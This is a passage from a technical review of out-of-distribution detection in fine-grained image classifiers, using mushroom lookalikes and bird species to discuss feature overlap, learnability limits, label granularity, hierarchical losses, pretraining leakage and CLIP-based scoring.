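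They also predicted that the highest logit would outperform the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. The Mahalanobis score takes all features into account, whereas a class's logit depends mainly on the features that matter for that class. The highest logit did better, with an AUROC of 88% against 60% on CIFAR-10 and 73% against 52% on the hard ImageNet split. This is weaker support, because a distance over hundreds of features can fail for many reasons. However, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given unknown set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average, which fits the idea that the other features hurt the score.

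Most of these tests used broad categories such as cats and buses, so applying the hypothesis to species of one genus is partly an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the logit is computed the same way and related species share more features than cats and buses do.

If the hypothesis is right, a classifier can miss an unfamiliar object when familiar ones are in the same photograph. In a photograph of a basket of field mushrooms with one yellow stainer among them, the field mushrooms supply all the familiar features, so the logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

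### Details that training gave no reason to keep

An encoder learns features that help separate the known classes. If cap shape, gills and overall colour are enough to tell field mushrooms, horse mushrooms and chanterelles apart, a feature for bright yellow flesh at the base of the stem would not lower the loss. Even if the encoder did learn that feature, training could turn it into evidence for an edible species, because horse mushrooms yellow slightly when bruised.

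In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of images correctly. When they tested it on pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 54%. Fur and legs, which dogs also have, are enough to tell a cat from a truck.

Once two images have the same features, no later step can tell them apart. Logits, softmax probabilities and feature distances are all functions of the feature vector z, so equal inputs give equal scores. Partial overlap also sets a limit. Let o be the area that lies under both the known and the unknown distribution of features, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the distributions are identical. Any rule that accepts or rejects images by their features then satisfies

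share of unknowns accepted ≥ share of knowns accepted − (1 − o)

If o is 0.7 and the system accepts 95% of known images, it must accept at least 65% of the unknown ones. Better tuning cannot lower this minimum, because it applies even to a rule designed with full knowledge of the unknown class.

To estimate how much overlap remains in practice, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both known and unknown images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed more than five points below 100%. They call this gap irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear oracle might extract more from the same features. However, the overlap could be much larger for species of the same genus, because ImageNet-OOD contains no organisms and leaves out pairs that people confuse.

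The features can also contain a detail that has too little influence on the score. The best ordinary scores fell well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues closed much of the gap by choosing which feature directions the Mahalanobis score used. But the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and on iNaturalist images. The best directions depended on the unknown class, which a developer does not normally have at training time.

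A classifier may accept a lookalike because its encoder doesn't capture the distinguishing detail, or because its score doesn't use that detail. A developer can often tell which by collecting photographs of a few likely lookalikes, leaving the encoder unchanged, and training a linear classifier to separate their features from those of the nearest known species. If the linear classifier succeeds on new photographs, the detail is in the features and a better score may be able to use it. If it fails despite plenty of examples, the encoder probably needs to change.

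The fur seal photographs in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests held enough detail to tell the seals from the known classes, but the tests don't show whether the original encoder discarded that detail or the score didn't use it.

### What no amount of known images can guarantee

Even with a very large collection of known images, no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which unknown distributions matter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The intuition is that, for any fixed score, one can imagine an unknown class made up of exactly the images that the score ranks highest.

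Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, work out which assumptions would help make the task learnable. They call it learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known images, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of training images grows. The algorithm must do so for every combination of known and unknown classes under consideration, whatever proportion of the images it meets in use are unknown.

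Overlap between known and unknown images can make this impossible. Suppose field mushrooms and yellow stainers look identical in photographs taken from directly above, with the stem hidden. Such photographs make up 20% of the field mushroom photographs and 40% of the yellow stainer photographs, and the rest are easy to tell apart. Let α be the proportion of users' photographs that show yellow stainers.

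- If the system accepts the photographs from above, it makes errors on 0.4α of all photographs.
- If it rejects them, it makes errors on 0.2(1 − α).

Accepting the views from above gives fewer errors than rejecting them only when α is below one third. The training images contain only field mushrooms, so neither α nor the 40% figure can be estimated from them, however many there are. If half of the photographs show yellow stainers, a system that accepts the views from above has an error rate of 20%, compared with 10% if it rejects them.

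Fang and colleagues express the obstacle as a condition on the lowest achievable error. Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a decision rule h on known images and R_out(h) its error rate on unknown ones. The task is learnable only if, for every α,

min_h [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h)

In words, a single rule must be able to do as well on known and unknown images together as the best specialised rules do on each. In the example, accepting everything gives no errors on known images, and rejecting everything gives none on unknown ones. The right-hand side is therefore zero, while the left-hand side is 0.1 when α is one half.

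Fang and colleagues' theorem for overlapping classes assumes that some available rule classifies every known image correctly. The theorem no longer applies if the known classes also overlap with each other, as field and horse mushrooms may. Fang and colleagues conjecture that the task is then learnable in some special cases. They say that some tasks with similar unknown classes may involve overlap, but leave a theory of such tasks as an open question. The theorem therefore gives reason for caution about lookalikes, but does not prove that any particular species is undetectable.

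Even when known and unknown classes do not overlap, out-of-distribution detection may not be learnable. A finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an unknown class could lie in any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that the problem persists even under a weaker standard of learnability, where the number of images required can depend on the distributions.

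They also show that a gap between known and unknown images is enough to solve the problem. If every unknown image lies more than some distance τ from every possible known image, the system can accept only images within τ of a training image. This rule never accepts an unknown image, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training set covers them more densely. Even without a gap, the task is learnable under the weaker standard if known and unknown images do not overlap and the density of one group changes smoothly enough.

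The distance rule needs more training images to reject lookalikes, because τ is small for them and the images have to cover the known classes more densely. In a space with 20 dimensions, covering the same region with balls of half the radius takes about 2²⁰ times as many balls, or roughly a million. Real images are probably less spread out than this worst case, but a smaller τ still requires more of them. If the encoder maps a yellow stainer to the same features as a field mushroom, τ is zero in feature space, however different the photographs are.

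Even a perfect model of the known images would not show how unknown images differ from them. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single measurement x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for known images and mean 2 for unknown ones, both with variance 1. Scoring images by their exact probability density under the known distribution favors values near 0 and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Favoring low values of x instead gives 92.1%, the best possible result. This second score describes the known images poorly, but it separates the two groups better because it uses the direction in which the unknown images lie. For mushrooms, such information has to come from outside the known images, for instance from a field guide's list of dangerous lookalikes.

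Li and colleagues conclude that it is a fundamental mistake to detect unknown classes with a classifier trained only on known ones. This seems right if the goal is a guarantee, but the classifier's scores are still informative in practice. Lang and colleagues measured an AUROC well above 50% even for unknown birds from a known genus. Objects with a class's familiar features usually belong to that class, but this link is least reliable for lookalikes.

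### Would a better classifier be enough?

The main reason for optimism comes from Vaze and colleagues, who found that, among the models they compared, those more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. They explain this through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with probability p are correct. Minimising cross-entropy on unlimited data produces a calibrated classifier, so more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and their low probabilities should indicate errors more reliably.

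The explanation is incomplete because this definition of calibration covers only images from known classes. A mushroom identifier could be perfectly calibrated on its three species and still assign every yellow stainer to one of them with a probability of 0.995.

The familiarity hypothesis provides a better argument for the same conclusion. A harder classification task requires more detailed features, and some of them may happen to distinguish an unknown class. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, with ten known and ten unknown classes. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though they still scored images only by the logits of the ten known classes. But CIFAR-100's classes come in groups of five related ones, so the extra classes probably included close relatives of many unknown ones. A developer who cannot get photographs of close relatives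 should expect a smaller gain.

Accuracy on the known classes alone cannot ensure that a classifier rejects lookalikes. The network that confused dogs with cats could go from 95% to 100% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning a single feature that separates cats from dogs. There are also counterexamples in realistic settings. Lang and colleagues found a training method that improved the rejection of same-genus birds but somewhat reduced accuracy, and Chen and colleagues found that a stronger encoder could increase confident false acceptances.

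More scatter plots of accuracy against AUROC will not settle how much better classifiers can help reject unknown categories, because the models plotted differ in too many ways. For example, Vaze and colleagues note that one model that departed from their trend had been pretrained on data that included the unknown categories. A decisive experiment would use encoders pretrained without the unknown species and raise accuracy by changing one thing at a time, such as the number of images per known species. It would measure false acceptance only on unknown species from known genera, keep the rejection rate for known species fixed, and repeat the linear test on frozen features after each change.

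If false acceptance kept falling towards zero as accuracy on the known classes rose, developers could concentrate on improving ordinary classification. If it levelled off but the linear test could still separate the species, the problem would be the score. If the linear test also failed, the model would probably lack the features needed to tell the species apart, and raising accuracy further on the same known classes would be unlikely to add them.

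## How fine the training labels should be, and whether to train on a label tree

A classifier of bird families should accept an unseen species that belongs to a known family. A developer therefore has to choose the level at which the system reports novelty. The choice of training labels is separate, because a classifier trained on species can still be set up to report only families.

Training labels also affect which kinds of novelty a network can detect at all. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on the same pictures, labelled either by object (300 classes) or by style, such as painting or clipart (five classes). On unseen objects in familiar styles, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 75.1% with object labels and 51.4% with style labels. The difference comes from the labels,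 although 300 labels also carry more information than five.

### Training on species, genera, families or orders

Lang and colleagues ran the main experiment on label granularity with the birds in iNat2021-OSR, their benchmark graded by hop distance. They trained separate ResNet-50 models from scratch on species, genus, family or order labels, then tested each model at its own level and every coarser one, using the maximum logit score. Tests of the genus model start at two hops, for example, because an unseen species one hop away belongs to a genus the model was trained on.

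The table gives the AUROC of the model trained on labels at the test level. It also compares that model's accuracy on known birds with the species model's accuracy. Lang and colleagues converted the species model's predictions to the coarser level by looking up each predicted species in the tree. Accuracy is averaged over categories, so a small order counts as much as a large one.

| Test level | Known categories | Unknown birds | AUROC, matched labels | Accuracy, matched labels | Accuracy, species labels |
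|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 745 | 1 hop | 68.0% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Genus | 379 | 2 hops | 76.0% | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Family | 105 | 3 hops | 77.4% | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Order | 26 | 4 hops | 73.2% | 75.5% | 85.1% |

Species labels gave the best rejection at every distance, beating the matched models by at most about ten points of AUROC in the plot. So even a developer who only wants to know whether a bird belongs to a known order gets better rejection by training on species labels.

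Lang and colleagues attribute this to accuracy. The species model also classifies known birds better at every coarser level, by 2.1 points for genera, 7.1 for families and 9.6 for orders, and Vaze and colleagues had found that more accurate classifiers tend to reject better. Some of the accuracy gap may come from class imbalance. The dataset has roughly equal numbers of images per species, but some orders contain far more species than others, so an order model is trained on very unbalanced classes. Giving rare orders more weight during training would show how much of the gap remains.

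The coarser tests also leave out unseen species of known genera, because all the known images come from the 745 training species. A genus identifier will receive images of such birds in use and should accept them. The species model tends to give them lower scores than its training species, as its AUROC of 68% at one hop shows, so it may wrongly reject some of them. The experiment does not show whether a genus model would handle them better. A test of a genus identifier should therefore include them as known images.

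Finer labels do not help in every visual task. Lang and colleagues cite work by Van Horn and colleagues in which fine labels hurt the detection of objects from coarse categories. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues found that coarser labels significantly improved weakly supervised localization, in which a model learns to outline objects from image labels alone. Labels of intermediate granularity worked best. This is probably because outlining a bird requires features that respond to the whole animal, while species labels can reward a feature that responds only to the stripe above its eye. However, a classifier may need that kind of feature to reject a lookalike.

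### What merged labels hide

The account based on accuracy leaves open how a label such as "dog" affects the features. Long and colleagues give a geometric answer for a linear classifier. Suppose the inputs of each known class i are scattered evenly around a centre μ_i. They define the semantic difference space as all directions that can be built from the differences between centres:

S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, μ_2 − μ_3, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}

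Under mild assumptions about training, the classifier's weights provably shrink to zero in every direction outside S. If an unknown class differs from a known one only in those directions, both produce the same distribution of outputs, so no score computed from the outputs can separate them.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements of a mushroom, its cap colour and the strength of its yellow stain. If the known classes are the field mushroom and the chanterelle, neither of which stains, their centres differ only in colour. A yellow stainer with a white cap then gets the same outputs as a field mushroom. Adding the horse mushroom, which yellows slightly, as a separate class brings the stain into S, but the classifier may then treat the stain as evidence for a horse mushroom.

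With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions. In the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-50, that means at most 25 dimensions for the 26 bird orders and at most 744 for the 745 species. The proof is for a linear layer on fixed inputs and does not fully carry over to a deep network that learns its own features. Long and colleagues extend the result to non-linear models, but only under strong conditions such as independent inputs.

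Their experiment with ImageNet's dog breeds is closer to practice. They picked 100 breeds as known and held back 26. They trained one set of ResNet-50s to classify the 100 breeds separately, and another to classify them all as "dog" alongside 99 classes of other things. They trained all the networks from scratch, with three runs for each setup.

| Score on unseen breeds against known breeds | One "dog" class | 100 breed classes |
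|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Range over 15 detection methods | 50.0–53.0% | 58.9–76.5% |

When the networks were trained with one dog class, every method performed close to chance at rejecting unseen breeds, including five that changed the training. A developer who expects to reject unseen breeds therefore cannot fix the problem by switching to another score. The comparison is imperfect because the networks with one dog class also had to learn 99 other classes, so the label level was not the only difference.

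Long and colleagues ran a further test that avoids this problem. They kept all the ImageNet training images and merged each label into its parent category in WordNet. Across their unknown sets, the best detection method did worse with the merged labels. So did a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown images, which suggests that the features had lost useful detail. This agrees with the bird experiment, which used a different dataset, though the WordNet tree is a poor guide to appearance.

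The effect of fine labels on accuracy is less consistent. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) tested how well networks separate animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 98.4% when they were trained on those two labels and 99.2% when they were trained on the ten individual classes. *Grafit* (2020) reported that training on finer labels did not necessarily give better results than training on coarse ones when networks were tested on coarse classes in iNaturalist.

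Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues help explain the disagreement in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025). They trained small networks to sort eight subclasses into two groups. Fine labels usually helped when the network had many parameters per training image, and coarse labels were better when it had few. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, or roughly 120 for each of the 210,323 bird photographs, so the bird experiment is probably a case where fine labels help.

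The effect of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. When cats and dogs formed one group and cars and trucks the other, fine labels never gave higher accuracy, because a network can separate animals from vehicles without separating cats from dogs. When cats were grouped with trucks and dogs with cars, fine labels consistently helped. Pirovano and colleagues measured only accuracy on known classes. Fine labels may still improve rejection where they leave accuracy unchanged, because the features that separate cats from dogs could help a classifier detect an unfamiliar animal.

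### When some images have only coarse labels

Real image collections seldom have a species label for every image. *Hyperbolic Learning with Supervision from any Granularity* points out that annotators choose how specific a label to give based on their expertise and the image quality, so one person writes "bird" where another writes "Laysan albatross". Discarding the coarsely labeled images wastes training data, but using them carelessly can teach the classifier to accept unseen species that look like known ones.

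The usual loss for a coarse label adds up the probabilities of all the known classes under it. For an image labelled only "Agaricus", the genus of the field mushroom, the loss is

−log(p_field + p_horse)

Suppose the image shows a yellow stainer, and nobody has supplied species labels for yellow stainers. The loss is zero if the classifier is certain that the image shows a field mushroom, so training rewards the confusion that the developer wants to prevent.

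*Arbor* (2026) points out that this loss is exact only if every species in a group is equally likely to receive a coarse label, which is false if one species always does. It adds an extra class to each affected group for the species without labels of their own, and learns how to divide the group's probability between that class and the named species. On iNaturalist-2019, accuracy on the species without fine labels was 68%, compared with 46% for the strongest baseline. These species appear in training, so they are not strictly unknown. The result is still a reason to check, before merging datasets, whether "Agaricus" was used for blurry photos of field mushrooms or is the only label the yellow stainers have.

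### Adding the tree to the loss

A classifier trained on species labels receives no direct signal that field and horse mushrooms are closer to each other than to chanterelles. Lang and colleagues tested two ways to use that information, one that encourages the encoder to represent the groups in the label tree and one that discourages the encoder from representing them.

Both add a linear layer, or head, for each level of the tree. All the heads read the same features. Let level t = 0 be species and levels 1 to T the coarser ones. For image i, y_i^t is the correct label at level t, and p^t is the probability from that level's head. The hierarchy-supportive loss adds the cross-entropy over all levels:

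L_HS = Σ_(t=0…T) Σ_i −log p^t(y_i^t | x_i)

Suppose the correct species, genus, family and order for an image receive probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The four terms are then 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05. Plain training would use only the species term, 0.69. The other three reward features that an entire genus or family shares.

Lang and colleagues suspected that such shared features cause the familiarity trap. Their hierarchy-adversarial loss therefore subtracts the coarser terms. Writing L_t for the total cross-entropy at level t,

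L_HA = L_0 − λ Σ_(t=1…T) L_t

where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. Simply minimising this would fail, Lang and colleagues explain, because the coarse heads could raise their own loss without any change in the features. A genus head could recognise a genus perfectly and give it a probability of zero. The loss would look excellent while the encoder still held all the information about genera.

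The encoder and the coarse heads therefore have to work against each other:

min over θ, ω^0 of max over ω^1, …, ω^T of L_HA

Here θ denotes the encoder's parameters and ω^t those of the head at level t. Because the coarse terms carry a minus sign, maximising L_HA over the coarse heads makes them as accurate as possible. One sentence in the paper's main text describes these heads as maximising their own loss, which contradicts the formula. Training pushes the encoder towards features from which even good heads cannot predict the genus, family or order.

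Gradient reversal does this within ordinary training. A gradient measures how a small change in a parameter or feature would change the loss. Each training step works as follows.

1. The encoder turns an image into features, and every head predicts a label from them.
2. The program computes the cross-entropy of each head.
3. Each head, coarse ones included, adjusts its weights to lower its own cross-entropy.
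4. The species gradient passes back to the encoder as usual. Each coarse gradient first passes through a reversal layer, which leaves features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies gradients by −λ on the way back.
5. The encoder adds up the gradients it receives and adjusts its weights. The update favours features that lower the species loss and raise the coarse losses.

Suppose strengthening either the feature for the ring on the stem or the feature for the stain would reduce the species loss by 0.3. Several Agaricus species share the ring, and strengthening its feature would also reduce the genus loss by 0.8, while strengthening the stain feature would not change the genus loss. With one coarse level, supportive training gives the ring a push of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and the stain a push of 0.3. Adversarial training with λ = 0.25 gives the ring 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 and the stain 0.3,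 so the stain, which sets a species apart, now grows faster than the ring.

If λ is 0.5, the push on the ring becomes −0.1, and training weakens a feature that helps identify species. Training cannot fully meet both aims, because the species determines the genus. Lang and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero to a final value α, and report most results for α = 0.25.

### What the two losses did for lookalikes

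The table gives results for the maximum logit score on unknown species one hop from the known ones. Each figure is the mean over five models, followed by the standard deviation. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of accepted images that are known and recall is the share of known images that are accepted. Guessing would give 50% because the test used equal numbers of known and unknown images.

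| Measure | Plain | Supportive | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, birds | 68.0 ± 0.3 | 69.3 ± 0.5 | 69.9 ± 0.5 |
| AUROC, insects | 75.3 ± 0.3 | 76.6 ± 0.3 | 76.6 ± 0.4 |
| AUPR, birds | 64.8 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.5 |
| AUPR, insects | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 74.9 ± 0.4 | 75.9 ± 0.5 |
| Accuracy, birds | 67.4 ± 0.3 | 66.6 ± 0.4 | 67.6 ± 0.3 |
| Accuracy, insects | 82.9 ± 0.3 | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

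Lang and colleagues conclude that encouraging a model to follow the label tree (supportive training) has little effect on rejecting lookalikes, while discouraging it (adversarial training) helps. Their AUROC figures hardly support that contrast. Supportive training raised AUROC by 1.3 points on both birds and insects, and adversarial training raised it by 1.9 points on birds and 1.3 on insects. The 0.6-point difference on birds has a standard error of about 0.3, with five models for each method, and the gains on insects are the same.

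The AUPR results support their reading more strongly. Adversarial training raised AUPR by 4.3 points on birds and 1.4 on insects, compared with 1.1 and 0.4 for supportive training. An unknown image near the top of the ranking lowers AUPR more than one in the middle, so the adversarial loss probably moved down the ranking some of the unknown birds that looked most familiar, which are the cases the familiarity trap describes.

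Greater distance between known and unknown species cannot fully explain why adversarial and supportive training both improved AUROC. Lang and colleagues averaged the features of each bird species and compared the centres of unknown species with those of known ones. Adversarial training, here with α = 0.35, moved the unknown species away from known species of the same genus, while supportive training moved them closer. Overlap also depends on how widely the images of each species scatter around its centre, which these distances do not measure.

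Another possibility is that any extra task for the heads improves the features somewhat, regardless of its gradient's direction. A developer could check this by replacing the real genera with random groups of species. If the gain remained, it would not come from grouping related species.

Lang and colleagues also show photographs of eight unknown birds that the plain model accepted with the highest logits. The adversarial model was less confident about all eight, but its confidence stayed above 0.9 for three. The supportive model was less confident than the plain model about seven. Almost any other model would be less confident about these photographs, because Lang and colleagues picked them for the plain model's extreme scores.

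Other scores gave mixed results. With groups of five models and a score based on the distance to the nearest training image, Lang and colleagues found that adversarial training raised AUROC from 64.1% to 67.8% on birds and from 72.6% to 76.4% on insects. The improved figures are still below the 70.1% and 78.0% that plain training achieved with the maximum logit. With a score based on disagreement among the five models, adversarial training lowered AUROC on insects from 74.6% to 72.0%.

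Adversarial training consistently made it harder to reject more distant unknowns, while supportive training could make it easier. Features shared by all birds help show that a beetle is not a bird, but the adversarial loss suppresses them. Adversarial training could therefore do more harm than good in a mushroom identifier that users point at bracket fungi and garden ornaments as well as yellow stainers.

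Supportive training also makes mistakes on known images milder. Lang and colleagues report that the share of birds placed in the right order rose from 89.8% to 91.1%, although species accuracy fell slightly. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) found a similar pattern for 82 species of microscopic algae. A model trained on all taxonomic levels matched a species-only model on species and was substantially better at higher levels. Better accuracy at higher levels helps a system that falls back to a parent category when its prediction is uncertain.

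Lang and colleagues varied α from 0 to 0.5 on the birds. As α grew, rejection of one-hop species improved and accuracy on known species fell, but when α became too large, both got worse. They ran this sweep on the same unknown birds used in the main results, so the reported gain on birds may be slightly inflated if they chose 0.25 from it. The insect results used the same value and are less exposed to this problem. When there are no unknown images to tune on, they suggest a small α that doesn't reduce accuracy on known validation images.

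The sweep also shows that rejection can improve while accuracy falls, contrary to the trend Vaze and colleagues observed across models. Supportive training on birds had a small effect of the same kind, raising AUROC by 1.3 points and lowering accuracy by 0.8. A developer therefore cannot choose between these losses by accuracy alone.

No independent group appears to have repeated the adversarial experiment on other data. Bahavan and colleagues mention it in their 2026 work on fine-grained rejection only to note that it requires a label tree, which many fields lack. Lang and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for food, art or medicine.

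### Putting the tree into the shape of the feature space

Instead of adding heads, a developer can fix the position of each class in advance so that related classes lie close together. Ordinary space is cramped for this purpose, because the number of branches in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. In hyperbolic space, the available room also grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A common model of it is the Poincaré ball, which contains all points x with a length below 1 and measures distance as

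d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

Along a line from the centre, the step from 0 to 0.1 has a hyperbolic length of 0.20, while the step from 0.85 to 0.95 has a length of 1.15. So broad categories can be placed near the centre, and there is room for many species near the edge.

In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) first place every category of the label tree in a ball in hyperbolic space. They adjust the positions until the distance between two categories matches the number of steps between them in the tree and all categories at one level are equally far from the centre. Then they freeze the positions and train an encoder to put each image near its class. The logit of a class is the negative distance from the image to that class. They expect unrelated unknown images to be placed near the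 centre, where all classes are about equally far away, and related ones to be placed between the known classes.

With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the hyperbolic classifier helped much more with distant unknowns than with near ones. Averaged over all unknown sets, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 77.1% to 82.4%. On the two near sets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it rose only from 77.5% to 78.0%. Of the 13 scores that Kasarla and colleagues tried, eight improved on the near sets and five got worse. The best score on the near sets reached 79.1% with the ordinary classifier and 78.8% with the hyperbolic one.

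Two other tests were more favourable. With 100 ImageNet classes as known, the best AUROC on near unknowns rose from 84.6% to 87.9%. Those unknowns are near the full thousand ImageNet classes, though, and not necessarily near the hundred the network learned. When Kasarla and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into known and unknown halves, AUROC rose from 77.8% to 82.6%. Many unknown classes there have a known sibling, such as another kind of tree or fish, so this result bears most directly on lookalikes. Siblings in CIFAR-100 are still much easier to tell apart than species of one genus.

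It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tree. In a comparison over five scores, moving to hyperbolic space without a tree lowered FPR95 for four, and adding the tree helped further, but the comparison did not include the same tree in Euclidean space. An older method that reproduced the tree's distances far less faithfully reached a slightly higher overall AUROC than the new one (83.5% against 82.4%), although its accuracy on known classes was 12 points lower. This is another case in which the more accurate classifier was not better at rejection, mostly because of distant unknowns.

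*Beyond Flat Labels* (2026) directly compared ordinary and hyperbolic space for naming species, including some absent from training, but did not test how well either rejects unseen species. The ordinary version gave the highest species accuracy on iNaturalist photographs, while the hyperbolic version did better on rare and visually ambiguous species. For developers mainly worried about unseen species from known genera, the evidence for training on species labels is stronger than the evidence for any of these ways of using the label tree.

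## Starting from a pretrained model

Lang and colleagues had 210,323 bird photographs to train on. A developer with a few thousand mushroom photographs cannot train a good encoder from random weights, and will usually start from one someone else trained on a larger collection.

Fine-tuning such an encoder continues its training on the known classes and can change every weight. Freezing the encoder and training only the linear layer on top takes less compute. A vision-language model, trained on pictures and their captions, needs no photographs of the known classes. It compares the user's photograph with the written names of the known classes and picks the closest. In each case, someone other than the developer chose the pretraining images, which may include classes that the developer's test treats as unknown.

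### Leakage from pretraining

Suppose an encoder was pretrained to classify 5,000 species of fungi, including the yellow stainer. It probably has a feature for the yellow stain. A developer fine-tunes it on three edible species, tests whether it rejects yellow stainers, and gets a high AUROC. This score overstates how well the model would reject a poisonous species outside the 5,000, because the encoder has learned no such feature for that species. This leakage can also happen without labels. An encoder such as DINOv2, which learns from images alone, can learn to detect the stain if its training images include enough yellow stainers.

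The Semantic Shift Benchmark limits leakage by its choice of pretraining data. ImageNet, the usual choice, has many bird species as labels, so Vaze and colleagues pretrained on Places, a collection of scenes such as beaches and airfields. The beach images may include gulls and the airfield images will include aircraft, but the labels don't require a model to tell two gulls or two Airbus variants apart. Lang and colleagues were stricter and trained from scratch, which produces a weaker classifier than most developers would use.

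Neither precaution is available with web-scale models. The vision-language model CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. DINOv2's training set includes web pictures selected because they resemble those in existing datasets, several of them fine-grained. Benchmarks of common birds and airliners very likely overlap with both training sets. Proving that a species is absent would require checking the pictures themselves, because their captions may be wrong, vague or missing.

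How much leakage matters depends on which unknown classes the classifier will face in use. Photos of yellow stainers are common on the web, so a test that benefits from leakage may still predict how a mushroom app handles them. It is a much weaker guide to performance on the undescribed moths of Barro Colorado. A sensible test therefore uses unknown classes that are about as well covered on the web as those expected in use. A developer can also compare how well the system rejects commonly and rarely photographed species at the same hop distance. If it rejects only the commonly photographed ones well, leakage is a likely reason.

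### A better frozen encoder on aircraft

Chen and colleagues compared two encoders on FGVC-Aircraft, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. Replacing ResNet-50 with a frozen DINOv2 raised the share of known images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised high-confidence false acceptance from 48.4% to 86.9%. They conclude that stronger encoders can increase the risk from lookalikes.

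Both classifiers are weak. The ResNet-50 system fails on nine in ten known aircraft, and because it accepts so few images, it is less likely to accept unknown ones. The DINOv2 system rejects 47.5% of the known aircraft, and its AUROC is only 64.8%. The two false acceptance figures also cover different images, since the classifiers assign high confidence to different unknown aircraft.

Another result in the same paper undercuts the claim. To compare the softmax score with their own acceptance test, Chen and colleagues tightened its threshold until the DINOv2 system rejected 69.8% of known images.

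| System | Known images accepted with the right label | Confident unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.1% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2, default threshold | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2, stricter threshold | 29.5% | 32.6% |

With the stricter threshold, DINOv2 beats ResNet-50 on both measures. Much of the jump to 86.9% therefore came from where the threshold was set. The results still support the more modest claim that a better encoder does not remove the problem, since a system that rejects 70% of the known aircraft and still accepts a third of the confident unknown ones has little practical use.

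Freezing the encoder may be the larger problem. With the maximum logit as the score, the frozen DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 56.5% on aircraft, while Vaze and colleagues, who trained their whole ResNet-50 on the known variants, got 82.3% even on the hard unknown ones. The gap disappears on CUB, where the frozen DINOv2 reached 83.6%, between their figures for easy and hard species. The two groups' classifier training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about freezing. Freezing could plausibly hurt more on aircraft because two variants of an airliner may differ only in fuselage length, which a general encoder is unlikely to record precisely. Leakage may also help on CUB, since web collections hold far more captioned or sorted bird pictures than pictures sorted by aircraft variant.

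A developer with enough photographs to fine-tune should therefore try it before concluding that the score is at fault. Running the linear test on frozen features first, with a few likely lookalikes, shows whether the encoder already captures the detail that distinguishes them from the known categories.

### Scoring a photograph against class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training pulled the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To build a classifier, the developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a field mushroom" for each known class. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, give the resulting probability of class c as

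p_c = exp(cos(f, t_c) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(f, t_j) / τ)

f is the image's feature vector and t_c is the phrase's. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and dividing by the small constant τ magnifies differences between cosines. This is the same softmax as before, with cos(f, t_c)/τ as the logit. The standard score is again the highest probability, known as maximum concept matching in papers on vision-language models.

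The invented cosines below, with τ = 0.01, show what happens when two names mean nearly the same thing. "Meadow mushroom" is another common name for the field mushroom. Suppose "meadow mushroom" has a cosine of 0.318 with the first photograph and 0.27 with the second.

| Photograph | Field mushroom | Horse mushroom | Chanterelle | Highest probability | After adding "meadow mushroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
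| Field mushroom (known) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| False chanterelle (unknown) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The extra name splits the field mushroom's probability in two, so its photograph now scores below the photograph of the unknown class. When the names are true synonyms, this is easy to fix by adding up the probabilities of all names for each class before taking the highest, which gives the field mushroom 0.97 again.

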